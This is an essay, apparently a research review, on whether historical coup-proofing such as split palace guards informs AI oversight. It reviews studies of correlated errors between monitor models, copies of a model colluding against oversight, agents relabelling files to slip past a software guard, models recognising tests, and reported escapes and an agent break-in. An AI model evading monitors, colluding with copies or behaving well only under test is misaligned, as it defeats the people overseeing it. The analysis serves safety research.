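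Rulers kept armed subordinates loyal, or at least divided, through reward, fear, rivalry, indoctrination, surveillance and orderly succession. Each method depends on a human characteristic that AI systems may lack.

Rewards secure loyalty only if the recipient wants something the ruler can keep providing. Carthage fought a war against its own mercenaries because it hadn't paid them. In AI training, "reward" means a score that the training process uses to adjust the model's weights. The model doesn't accumulate this score for later use, and the scoring normally ends when training does. A developer therefore can't assume that a deployed monitor will stay honest to keep its reward, as a guard might to keep a salary, unless there is evidence that the model learned to care about something like a reward.

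Fear works on soldiers because each has one life and one career. Shutting down one copy of a model leaves the others running, so the threat of shutdown might not deter it. Threats could also endanger the ruler who made them. The Mamluks learned of Turanshah's reported threats while they were armed and standing next to him. A developer can often replace a model without warning it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that after the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a fresh run with additional alignment improvements. To do the same, a sultan would have had to dissolve a regiment overnight and raise a new one from childhood. Being able to replace a model this way gives overseers an advantage, but it depends on the response ratio, because the developer has to act before the model does.

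The claim about split oversight depends on rivalry, and copying weakens it most. The hypothetical officer resisted a coup only if its chance of success was below 4/(4 + *s*), where *s* was the value of the officer's future under the new rulers. For the guard commander, that limit was two thirds. Suppose the monitor is a copy of the AI system attempting the takeover, has the same goals, and would do better under the takeover than under people. If *s* is 16, the monitor resists only if the takeover's chance of success is below one fifth.

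The guard was also hard to bribe because its commander couldn't trust the plotters to keep their word. A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches may have less reason for doubt, since it can judge what the model is likely to do by what it would do in the same position. Both arguments apply only if the monitor has aims of its own and acts on them.

The Mamluks' owners spent ten to fifteen years indoctrinating each group of boys and could not undo a mistake. Developers can train a model in much less time, test it, go back to an earlier version and try again. They can also replay past failures to test new safeguards, which a ruler could not do with a coup. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and reviewers judged all of what the safeguards missed to be low in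 severity. But a flaw in one set of weights is present in every copy, whereas regiments trained separately went wrong separately. If the developer trains two monitors towards the same target, both may have the same flaw.

Overseers of AI gain most in surveillance. Secret police could open letters and plant informers, but people could keep their opinions to themselves, which is why the revolutions of 1989 came as such a surprise. Detectors that read a model's internal activity could in principle pick up a hidden intention before any action reveals it. A warning sign found in one copy of a model should also work for every other copy. The size of this advantage depends on how well people understand the model's internals, and so far they understand them only partly. A detector that recognises known kinds of deception might miss a new kind, and would then make the overseer too confident.

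Regimes were vulnerable when the ruler died, as al-Salih Ayyub's was in 1249. With AI, the succession problem comes from replacing the guard. An AI monitor doesn't die, retire or forget its instructions with age, but the people above it change, and they keep replacing the model. Each new version is like a new guard that has never faced a coup, so the old version's long record of good behaviour is only indirect evidence about the new one.

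### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An obvious response to the problem of copies is to use monitors from different companies. Researchers can measure whether this restores the independence that separate commanders gave armies, and several have done so.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

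Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. Two Meta models with a common base agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99%. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for which company made them. This is a problem for split oversight because developers will want accurate monitors, and those are more likely to make the same mistakes.

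The random baseline makes the overlap look somewhat worse than it is. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time.

Agreement among shared errors also leaves out how often both models err. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes this, dividing the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, 12 of them in common, and give the same wrong answer to 9 of those 12. Kim's measure gives 75% (9/12), and the other gives 32% (9/28).

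A monitor that only labels actions "safe" or "dangerous" can be wrong about a dangerous action in just one way, by labeling it safe, so two monitors that both miss the action always give it the same label. A developer needs to know how often the second monitor fails on the cases the first one gets wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closer to answering that. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets about what short texts imply. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many fully independent judges the panel was worth:

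*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. On the other two datasets they were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48. All nine were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli gives higher figures for human annotators, between 4.0 and 5.8, which suggests that people's errors overlapped less.

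For two judges, the formula gives 2/1.391, or 1.44, so the second judge was worth a little under half of an independent one. The judges were wrong on 32.5% of items on average. With a correlation of 0.391, two typical judges would both be wrong on about 19% of items, compared with 10.6% if they were independent. The second judge would therefore be wrong on 59% of the items that the first got wrong. That figure would be 32.5% for independent judges and 100% for identical copies.

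The benefit of adding a second judge depended heavily on which judges were paired. Correlations between paired judges ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, so the best pair was worth 1.72 independent judges and the worst 1.25. A developer who measures this overlap before choosing a second monitor could keep much more of the benefit than one who chooses by brand.

Voting is a poor way to use several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for letting any single monitor raise the alarm, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. They would also nearly always include a wrong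 one, so such a rule is useful only if the monitors seldom raise false alarms.

A developer also can't count on models to express low confidence when they make the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared an OpenAI model with several Anthropic models on 46 hard science questions and found that they gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence. The sample was very small, with as few as 12 shared errors in one comparison, so this is only weak evidence.

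All these figures come from quizzes and short texts in which nobody was trying to fool the judges. Kohli's judges are also about a year old or more, and newer models make fewer mistakes. The overlap could be larger or smaller when an AI agent is hiding something. Still, the overlap between different companies' models is large enough that the two-monitor calculation should use a measured figure.

### When a difference counts

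A sceptic can fairly complain that no precedent would survive such a long list of differences. Whenever history suggests that the danger from AI is smaller than people fear, somebody replies that AI is different in kind. People who argue this way always assume that the future system will be more capable than anything in the record and intelligent enough to get round any obstacle. They also describe it too vaguely to rule out whichever difference their argument needs, so no evidence can count against their belief. The sceptic can add that scholars with full archives still disagree about what caused past events, so people reasoning about a system that doesn't exist should expect to do worse.

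The complaint describes a real habit, and it applies to optimists as well. Someone who dislikes what happened in Sudan can say that monitors aren't militias as easily as someone else can say that a superintelligence isn't an army. The point about archives also applies to both sides, because if historians can't settle why East Germany fell, a lesson drawn from its fall is shaky too.

Some differences plainly matter, so refusing to consider any would be no better. The history of electricity or television can't show whether AI will replace human judgement, because neither technology could make judgements. The rule that a difference matters only if the mechanism depends on it can answer the complaint, as long as whoever raises a difference names the step in the mechanism that it breaks and says what evidence would show they are wrong.

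The mechanism behind palace guards had four steps. Under this rule, "a superintelligence would find a way" doesn't count until someone says which step it would get past, and "AI is too fast" is incomplete until someone supplies a response ratio. "The monitors are copies" counts immediately, because the mechanism required the second force to decide for itself, and copies might not decide independently.

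| What the mechanism needs | What could break it in AI | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The second watcher decides for itself | Shared weights or shared training | Choosing pairs with a low measured overlap |
| It has a stake in the present overseers | No salary, career or single life to lose | Nothing known; training it to report anyway is a different mechanism |
| It doesn't believe the plotters' promises | A copy can predict what another copy would do | Detectors that reveal a deal; dissimilar models |
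| It acts in time | Failures that take minutes and decisions that take an hour | Fast detectors, and delays before irreversible actions |

The first and last rows are matters of degree, and developers can measure them now. The second row damages the running claim most, because no one has shown that monitors have such a stake.

Many of the differences that help overseers don't support the claim either. Being able to read an AI's internals, replay its actions, retrain it and halt it quickly would help a single monitor as much as a pair. These abilities are reasons to be more hopeful about overseeing AI than about a sultan's chances of survival, but they also give a developer other ways to spend the money that a second monitor would cost.

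The rule can't settle every question about systems that nobody has built. A step that holds for today's models might fail for a future one, and no present measurement would reveal it. The precedent is then neither confirmed nor refuted for that model, and advocates on either side who claim to know the answer need evidence other than history.

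## Testing historical lessons on AI agents

Historians can't rerun Gabon's 1964 coup with a second armed force in the capital, so they can only compare Gabon with other, imperfectly matched countries. This is much less of a problem with AI agents, because a developer can give the same model the same task a thousand times with one monitor and a thousand times with two. Any difference in results beyond chance then comes from the second monitor.

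Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes that researchers treat principles from the study of human institutions as hypotheses and test them on matched populations of agents that differ only in their rules. One of the paper's seven principles, which is close to split oversight, is that evaluators should be independent, because agents that look distinct may share a model and its errors. Researchers could test this by comparing evaluators that record their verdicts separately with evaluators that confer first.

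Törnberg would score each set of rules on both what the agents achieve and whether they stay within the limits people set, since a rule can improve one and worsen the other. The proposal has no results yet, and its worked example is a journal for AI researchers that Törnberg designed and runs. But others have already run experiments of this kind.

### One game, five rules, seven models

Red-teaming usually means attacking an AI model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, does this to the rules around the models instead. Three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have up to three rounds to pay a target amount into a common fund. If the fund is still short at the end, all the remaining agents are eliminated, which stands in for consequences such as a shutdown. After an earlier round that falls short, a rule decides who goes:

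- nobody, until the final round (all or nothing)
- one agent at random
- whichever agent the others vote out
- the poorest agent
- the richest agent

Chen combined all 19 ways of dividing the 12 units with every target from 1 to 12, which makes 228 set-ups. Seven models played each set-up under each rule at least four times, for a total of 33,924 games. Only the clause stating the rule changed between prompts. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated.

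| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

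Changing only the rule moved the average by 22 percentage points for GPT-4.1 nano and by 58 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with the other models in between.

Suppose, for example, that three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents can reach it without the third. If the rule eliminates the poorest agent, they can contribute nothing in the first round, wait for the agent with 1 unit to be eliminated, and then meet the target. This rule eliminated a poorest agent in 30% to 87% of games, depending on the model.

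Chen then tested whether the payoffs or the wording caused this. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, deleting the sentence that named the poorest agent as the one to be eliminated reduced such eliminations from 81% to 22%, although the payoffs were identical. Over three rounds, the rate rose back to 65% because the agents worked out the hidden rule from who had been eliminated first. The experiment separated the rule's wording from its consequences more cleanly than any historian could.

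The safest rule depended on the model. A developer who had tested only Gemini 3 Pro would choose to eliminate the richest agent, but that was the worst of the five rules for Claude Haiku 4.5. The only consistent finding was that eliminating the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 set-ups. This is a weak warning against that rule, since four of the seven models did worse when the richest agent was eliminated instead.

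Six of the seven models did best under the all-or-nothing rule. But the only two that ever lost many agents under it were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the set and the ones that most need overseeing. Testing only the other five would have suggested, wrongly for these two, that the rule was almost perfectly safe.

These seven models resemble one another far more than any of them resembles a palace guard. They were trained on overlapping text, were given nearly the same prompt and played the same game. If the best rule for one model can be the worst for another, an arrangement that worked for rulers can't be presumed to work for AI without separate evidence that it works for the models in question.

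### Which rules carry over better

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a similar test on markets. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades, worth (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120. Chupilkin changed only how the agents traded.

In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and a program matches the offers. On average, the call market captured 88.6% of the possible gain and bargaining in random pairs captured 56.4%, with the other three institutions in between. The call market was best for three of the four models and pairwise bargaining was worst for three, so the ranking carried over between models better than in Chen's game.

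Some models still fell far short of the efficient result in some settings. In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or post their own. Experiments with people lead economists to expect this to be close to efficient. GPT-5 reached 89.1% efficiency, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 35.2%. Gemini did much better in pairwise bargaining, at 81.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in the auction (81.4%) than in bargaining (33.2%).

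Chupilkin suggests that the call market suits different models because the program handles most of the process once the offers are in. If that is right, an arrangement should carry over better when it depends less on what the agents choose to do. The palace guard would then be a weaker precedent, because its protection depended on soldiers choosing to resist. An automatic software lock would depend much less on a monitor's choices.

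Conditions matter for AI agents too, as they do for regimes. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) compares communities of AI agents that can make their own laws with communities that cannot, both when food is plentiful and when it is scarce. Five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds. They drop out if they run too short of fish, and they can destroy the stock by overfishing. Agents in the lawmaking communities can also write laws as short programs and vote on them.

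When fish were plentiful, 75% of communities with lawmaking lasted without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those without it. This difference is suggestive at best (p = 0.21 after correcting for multiple comparisons). When the fishery could not feed everyone, the shares were 2.5% with lawmaking and 0% without it. Giving the lawmaking communities a reserve at the start raised their share to 27.5%. A scholar who had studied only communities with plentiful fish might have recommended lawmaking to those without enough, where a reserve would have helped far more.

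### Agents that check other agents

None of these games includes a monitor. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) comes closer, with a writing system that divides the checking between two agents. One agent drafts a document, a second checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. The software enforces this restriction, so the third agent, unlike a human reviewer, cannot break it.

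Across 474 writing tasks, the checker marked 381 of 733 documents (52%) as containing at least one unsupported claim. In one task, the drafter had to write a literature review from a page of search results containing only titles, names and snippets. It first invented themes, which the checker rejected. By the fourth attempt, it refused to make anything up and offered four alternatives. The third agent scored this response 85 out of 100.

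This is encouraging but weak evidence for dividing the work, because Waites did not compare the system with an undivided one. The near-even split of verdicts, which Waites takes as a sign of real quality control, could also come from a checker that decided at random. Scores rose by 79% on average between first and last drafts, but the agent that gave them also wrote the comments the drafter was trying to satisfy. Every agent was a Claude 4.5 model, so the drafter and the checkers may have made the same errors. The system also wrote the paper about itself, under Waites's direction.

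Waites describes comparisons that could count against the idea. One would give all the jobs to a single agent. Another would tell the third agent to ignore the sources without blocking its access to them. If the divided system caught fabrication no better than these, the case for it would weaken.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared an agent's behaviour under different controls. The agent handles a confidential file that it may not send to an outside organisation without approval, although the outside specialist pays more than the in-house one. Without any rule, the agent broke the restriction in 46 of 384 episodes. There were no violations with either a detailed written rule or a software guard that tracked the file's original permission.

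The two zeros had different causes. Under the written rule, the agents never tried to send the file. With the guard, they tried in 51 episodes, and it blocked them each time. De Bruin's work on coups also separates attempts from successes, and an experiment on monitors needs to count both. The blocked attempts show that the guard can stop violations, but a model that stops attempting them because of a well-written prompt might start again when the prompt changes.

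A weaker guard checked only the file's current label. It let 22 violations through, all in scenarios where the agent could relabel the file first. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them. Two of the four models committed none, so testing only those two would have missed the guard's flaw.

### Can historical examples help classify AI failures?

Historical cases can also be useful without supplying a rule to copy. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes an early system that sorted 57 governance cases into seven kinds of failure, such as rules that nobody has the power to enforce. Thirty of the cases were historical, from fields such as nuclear policy, finance and public health. A language model's accuracy at classifying unseen cases rose from 0.75 to 0.83 when it was given examples from outside AI.

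Le and colleagues call this direct evidence that the kinds of failure recur. The evidence is thin, and they do not present it as a result of their current system. They do not report the number of test cases alongside the two figures. If there were twelve, the whole gain would be one more correct answer, ten instead of nine. Examples also show a model how the labels work, so AI cases or invented ones might have helped as much. And Le and colleagues drew the seven categories partly from older work on subjects such as nuclear proliferation and regulatory capture, so it is less surprising that older cases fit them.

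Matching AI cases to historical ones by similar wording put the right category among the top two guesses only 37% of the time, while a model that reasoned about the mechanism did so 86% of the time. This is consistent with the view of some philosophers that counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy.

Naming the kind of failure is easier than identifying the safeguard that failed. Le and colleagues compared their labels for eight disasters and scandals with the findings of official inquiries, and the labels matched on the failed safeguard in only four cases. Someone designing oversight needs to know which safeguard failed, because that is the part they would have to fix.

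### From a game to a working system

These experiments are much simpler than the systems they are meant to inform. Chen's agents could not talk to one another, form coalitions or lose anything except their place in the game. In OpenAI's July incident, however, Törnberg reports that about 1,200 agents discovered an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A rule that works among agents that cannot communicate might fail when agents can coordinate in this way.

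The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and many are small. Newer models may do better or worse, and Chen's table gives no reason to expect the change to be smooth. Chen therefore recommends that developers reuse the procedure rather than the benchmark's numbers, and repeat the tests whenever the model, prompt or rule changes.

A larger problem is that the prompt gives the agents their rules and often their goals. In Chen's standard prompt, the goal was to survive and become the richest. Replacing that with a cooperative goal lowered the rate at which GPT-5.1 eliminated the poorest from 87% to 68%. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) gave its agents hidden agendas and traumatic memories, then found that a charter and mediated discussion reduced power-seeking. That result may depend as much on the prompts as on the institutions.

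In a separate test, Rehm measured how much a script can change the result. Agents voted on a law that would remove one member, sometimes the voter itself. Adding one sentence to the prompt could change the share who voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that a claim about policy needs stronger checks of this kind than a claim that something is worth exploring. By that standard, a result from one prompt justifies trying other prompts but does not yet justify building anything.

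The agents may also detect that they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models identified the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. A simulated fishery with five agents and a fixed number of rounds is presumably even easier to recognise as a test.

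Researchers disagree about how much it matters if models recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Recognition matters most for oversight, because an agent planning to escape would have a strong reason to behave well in a drill.

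So a laboratory result still has to be extrapolated to deployment, which raises the problem of the extrapolator's circle again on a smaller scale. The gap between laboratory and deployment is much narrower than the gap between an army and a model, because researchers can test the same model that the developer will deploy. The developer can narrow it further by making the test environment resemble real work.

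### An experiment on split oversight

An experiment could directly test the claim about split oversight. An AI agent in a simulated company would do routine work, such as paying invoices and updating software, and would have the means to take control of the company's systems. The experimenters would instruct it to try to take control, and would run the same scenarios under five oversight arrangements.

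| Arrangement | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| One monitor | Baseline |
| One monitor with twice the computing budget | Shows what the same money buys without a split |
| Two copies of one model, either of which can stop the agent | Shows what a second copy adds |
| Two models with few shared errors, either of which can stop the agent | The claim itself |
| The same two models, either of which can approve an action alone | A split in name only |

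The last row is included because *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes two effects of adding an agent. A new agent can separate authority, so that an action needs more than one participant, or replicate it, so that one more participant can authorise the action alone. With replication, a plotting agent can try the second monitor if the first refuses. Both designs have two monitors, so a careless description would call both split oversight.

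The experimenters would record attempted takeovers, completed takeovers, false alarms and ordinary work finished. They would set the arrangements to produce the same rate of false alarms, because otherwise a pair of monitors that stopped everything would look excellent at preventing takeovers. In half the runs, they would replace the first monitor with one that approves everything, to test whether the second still stops takeovers. The palace guard's protection depended on the same step, because the second force had to act after the first had changed sides.

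Researchers should also decide in advance what result would refute the claim. Suppose they consider a second monitor worth having only if it prevents at least 5 more takeovers per 100 attempts than the single monitor with the doubled budget. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below 5 points, the claim is false for that model in those scenarios. If both arrangements really miss 20% of attempts, about 1,000 runs of each would give an 80% chance of getting this result. Testing five arrangements on each of six models would then take 30,000 runs, slightly fewer than Chen's games. The runs should cover many different scenarios, because 1,000 repeats of one scenario are evidence only about that scenario.

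Runs in which agents are told to attack can't show whether split oversight deters attacks or provokes them, so the experimenters need a second set without that instruction. Abdullah X offers a way to elicit attempts without asking for them. As the permitted route became less rewarding, the share of ungoverned episodes with a violation rose from 0% to 20.8%. The experimenters could make the permitted route equally unrewarding under one monitor and under two, then compare how often agents attempt violations.

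An agent that suspects it is being tested may attempt nothing under any arrangement, which could spoil these uninstructed runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. Repeating some runs with such an adjustment would be a partial remedy, since it would show whether the result depends on the agent's suspicion.

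One more variation would test whether split oversight works on AI agents for the same reason it worked against coups. Guards resisted because they expected to lose if the plotters won. The experimenters could tell some of the second monitors that a takeover would lead to their replacement, and tell others that the agent would keep them on. They could also let the agent offer the monitors deals. If the monitors facing replacement raise the alarm much more often, they may be resisting for a reason similar to the guards', although they may only be acting out the incentive in their prompt. If both groups raise the alarm equally often and the pair still outperforms the single monitor, split oversight works for those models, but for a different reason than it did for rulers.

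## Standards for historical evidence in AI safety arguments

Nobody has run that experiment yet, and developers have to choose oversight arrangements in the meantime. Some will reason from history, as governments have long done. Governments' experience shows some ways this reasoning goes wrong and a few habits that seem to help.

### The analogies behind the Vietnam War

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to explain why the United States intervened in Vietnam. Khong found that three analogies could account for the officials' choices: the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. Khong argues that officials used analogies to make sense of the situation they faced, and not only to justify policies they had already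 chosen.

Decision makers have often used historical analogies poorly. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) quotes Khong's explanation that they pick analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities". People who agree on an analogy can also disagree about what policy it supports. According to The New York Review of Books, President Lyndon Johnson learned from the Korean War that America should be firm and not fear using force. George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed escalation in Vietnam, learned from the same war that America should not fight a long, limited war.

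In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advise officials to list, before acting, what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. They then advise listing how the present resembles and differs from the past event the officials have in mind.

Neustadt and May think such lists might have helped President Harry Truman in 1950. Truman saw North Korea's invasion of the South as a repeat of the aggression of the 1930s. On that analogy, the aim was to drive the invaders back and restore the border, which the League of Nations had failed to do for its members. Truman then sent troops into North Korea, and China entered the war. Lists might have shown him that his analogy didn't cover the decision to go north.

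An official can list likenesses and differences and still mislead. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent President Johnson a memorandum, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, on whether the analogy was useful. Bundy found almost no likenesses and many differences. In his account, France had an unstable government and had used half a million troops to try to keep a colony, in a war that was unpopular at home. The United States was supporting an independent country, had committed few troops and had a popular president.

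Neustadt and May object to the choice of year. France in 1950 had not yet committed half a million men either, so a comparison with 1950 would have been much less reassuring. Some of the differences had also disappeared by the end of 1968, when the United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam and the war had become unpopular at home.

These stories can show how analogies fail, but not how often. Khong studied a war that went badly. Neustadt and May include some decisions they admire, such as Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis, but they picked their cases for teaching. Finding out how often analogies mislead requires counting right and wrong forecasts.

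### Do analogies improve forecasts?

Green and Armstrong made such a count for eight real conflicts in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). The details are in their 2004 working paper of the same title. Experts read short descriptions, disguised where necessary, of disputes such as a nurses' pay claim, a hostile takeover of a telephone company and a threat to bomb a neighbouring country's dam, then chose among three to six possible outcomes.

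Some experts simply made a forecast. Others first described as many similar cases as they could and listed the similarities and differences. They then rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10 and matched the case to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers used the outcome of the highest-rated case as that expert's forecast, even if the expert expected a different one.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
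|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, one case recalled | 38% |
| Structured analogies, two or more cases recalled | 56% |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The improvement from 32% to 46% is encouraging but uneven. Two of the eight conflicts account for about three quarters of it, and unaided experts did better on the nurses' dispute. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign experts to methods at random, so the people who could recall several cases from direct experience may simply have been better forecasters. But long experience doesn't seem to explain the result, since specialists with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others.

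Experts did worse when they overruled their own analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the analogies that expert had listed. Of those forecasts, 25% were right, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time.

Green and Armstrong suspect that people left to themselves stop at the first analogy that supports what they already think. Their example is American officials who approved an oil refinery in Maine because a similar site at Milford Haven, in Wales, seemed safe. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

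Asking for more cases can reveal failures that were left out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a school curriculum. Its members predicted that the project would take 18 to 30 months, but it took eight years. After they made the prediction, Kahneman asked the most experienced member about similar teams. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years.

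All eight conflicts in Green and Armstrong's study were between people, and presumably most of the cases the experts recalled were too. The study is a good reason to list many past coups before forecasting another, but it provides no evidence that such a list helps forecast what an AI system will do.

Acting out a situation may also predict its outcome better than comparing it with past cases. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in an earlier study by Green, having people act out a conflict reduced forecasting error by 47%. Structured analogies reduced it by 21% compared with unaided judgement. The two studies may not share a baseline, so the gap is only a rough guide. A developer can improve on role-play by running the actual AI system.

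### How AI policy uses history

Most people who bring history into AI policy use it for something less ambitious than forecasting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many of them use that history as something other than a template to copy.

Historical cases can supply concepts for AI oversight. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. Some writers have adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states refrain from racing to superintelligence because rivals could sabotage their AI infrastructure. History also supplies warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.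 One study in the review concludes that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Finally, history can widen the range of options. Statesmen of the 1940s seriously discussed giving up a monopoly on the bomb, which makes it easier to discuss equally drastic proposals for AI.

Hatz argues that none of these uses needs a close match between AI and nuclear weapons. That seems right for concepts and options, which don't predict anything, but it is harder to defend for warnings. One plan's failure shows that such plans can fail, but saying that a similar plan will fail for AI is a causal prediction, which needs a mechanism as much as a template does. Hatz does repeat two cautions from the literature, that we cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise and that the nuclear age is a sample of one.

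The review also has a selection problem. Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to recommend something for AI, so the review would miss scholars who tried the comparison, found it useless and wrote about something else. The 43 works are therefore better evidence of how people use the analogy than of whether it helps.

A workshop by RAND and the Long Run Institute also left it unclear whether historical cases had changed participants' thinking. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, describe how 12 participants worked backwards from an imagined good future with AI, heard three historical case studies over lunch and then repeated the exercise. In the afternoon they stopped disputing the scenarios and talked more broadly about institutions. The case studies may have caused this change, or perhaps participants had just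 become used to the exercise. Lempert and colleagues recommend designing future workshops so that organisers can distinguish between these explanations.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count historical case comparison as evidence for policy, alongside simulations and adversarial tests. They argue that policymakers needn't wait for harm to occur, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. That prediction is sound, but it comes from physics, and comparing past cases rarely provides grounds that firm.

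Two of Bommasani and colleagues' main cases are about concealment. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they stressed doubt in public. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that AI companies should disclose more and that independent parties should check those disclosures. They say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies or will follow the same path.

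This caveat is fair, and it weakens the argument more than it may appear to. Tobacco companies hid what they knew because disclosure would have cost them sales. If AI companies have different motives, that mechanism may not operate. The tobacco case still gives a reason to worry about secrecy, but the recommendation is justified mainly because separate evidence shows that AI companies are secretive. In a 2024 index, leading developers scored 31% on average for transparency about how they reduce risks, and 15% for transparency about their models' effects after release.

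The cases also provide little basis for comparison. The closest case to a control is nonprescription medicine, where companies have to give warnings and meet safety standards, but medicines differ from cigarettes in more than their labels. Bommasani and colleagues do include three regulatory successes, in pesticides, building codes and seat belts, and say how these differ from AI. For instance, a seat belt protects the person who wears it, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

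### Too late or too loose

There is a good argument against asking for much more rigour than this. Bommasani and colleagues quote an international scientific report on AI safety that describes an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave a society unprepared or make it too late to act. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. People die during a delay like that, but belts can still be fitted afterwards. There may be no second attempt after people lose control of an AI system.

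The opposite worry is that, if the standard is loose enough, people could use precedent to justify anything. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, argues that since the September 2001 attacks, politicians have increasingly picked analogies to defend positions they already held. An earlier example is the Suez crisis of 1956, when the British prime minister Anthony Eden compared Egypt's seizure of the canal to Hitler's early moves.

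People can draw very different lessons from one precedent, as the Vietnam War shows. In Mumford's account, President George W. Bush thought of Vietnam after the 2001 attacks because he wanted Americans to expect a long war. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, thought of it because he saw no coherent strategy. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, opposed pauses in the bombing because they reminded him of Vietnam. Opponents of the later war in Iraq used Vietnam against all three men.

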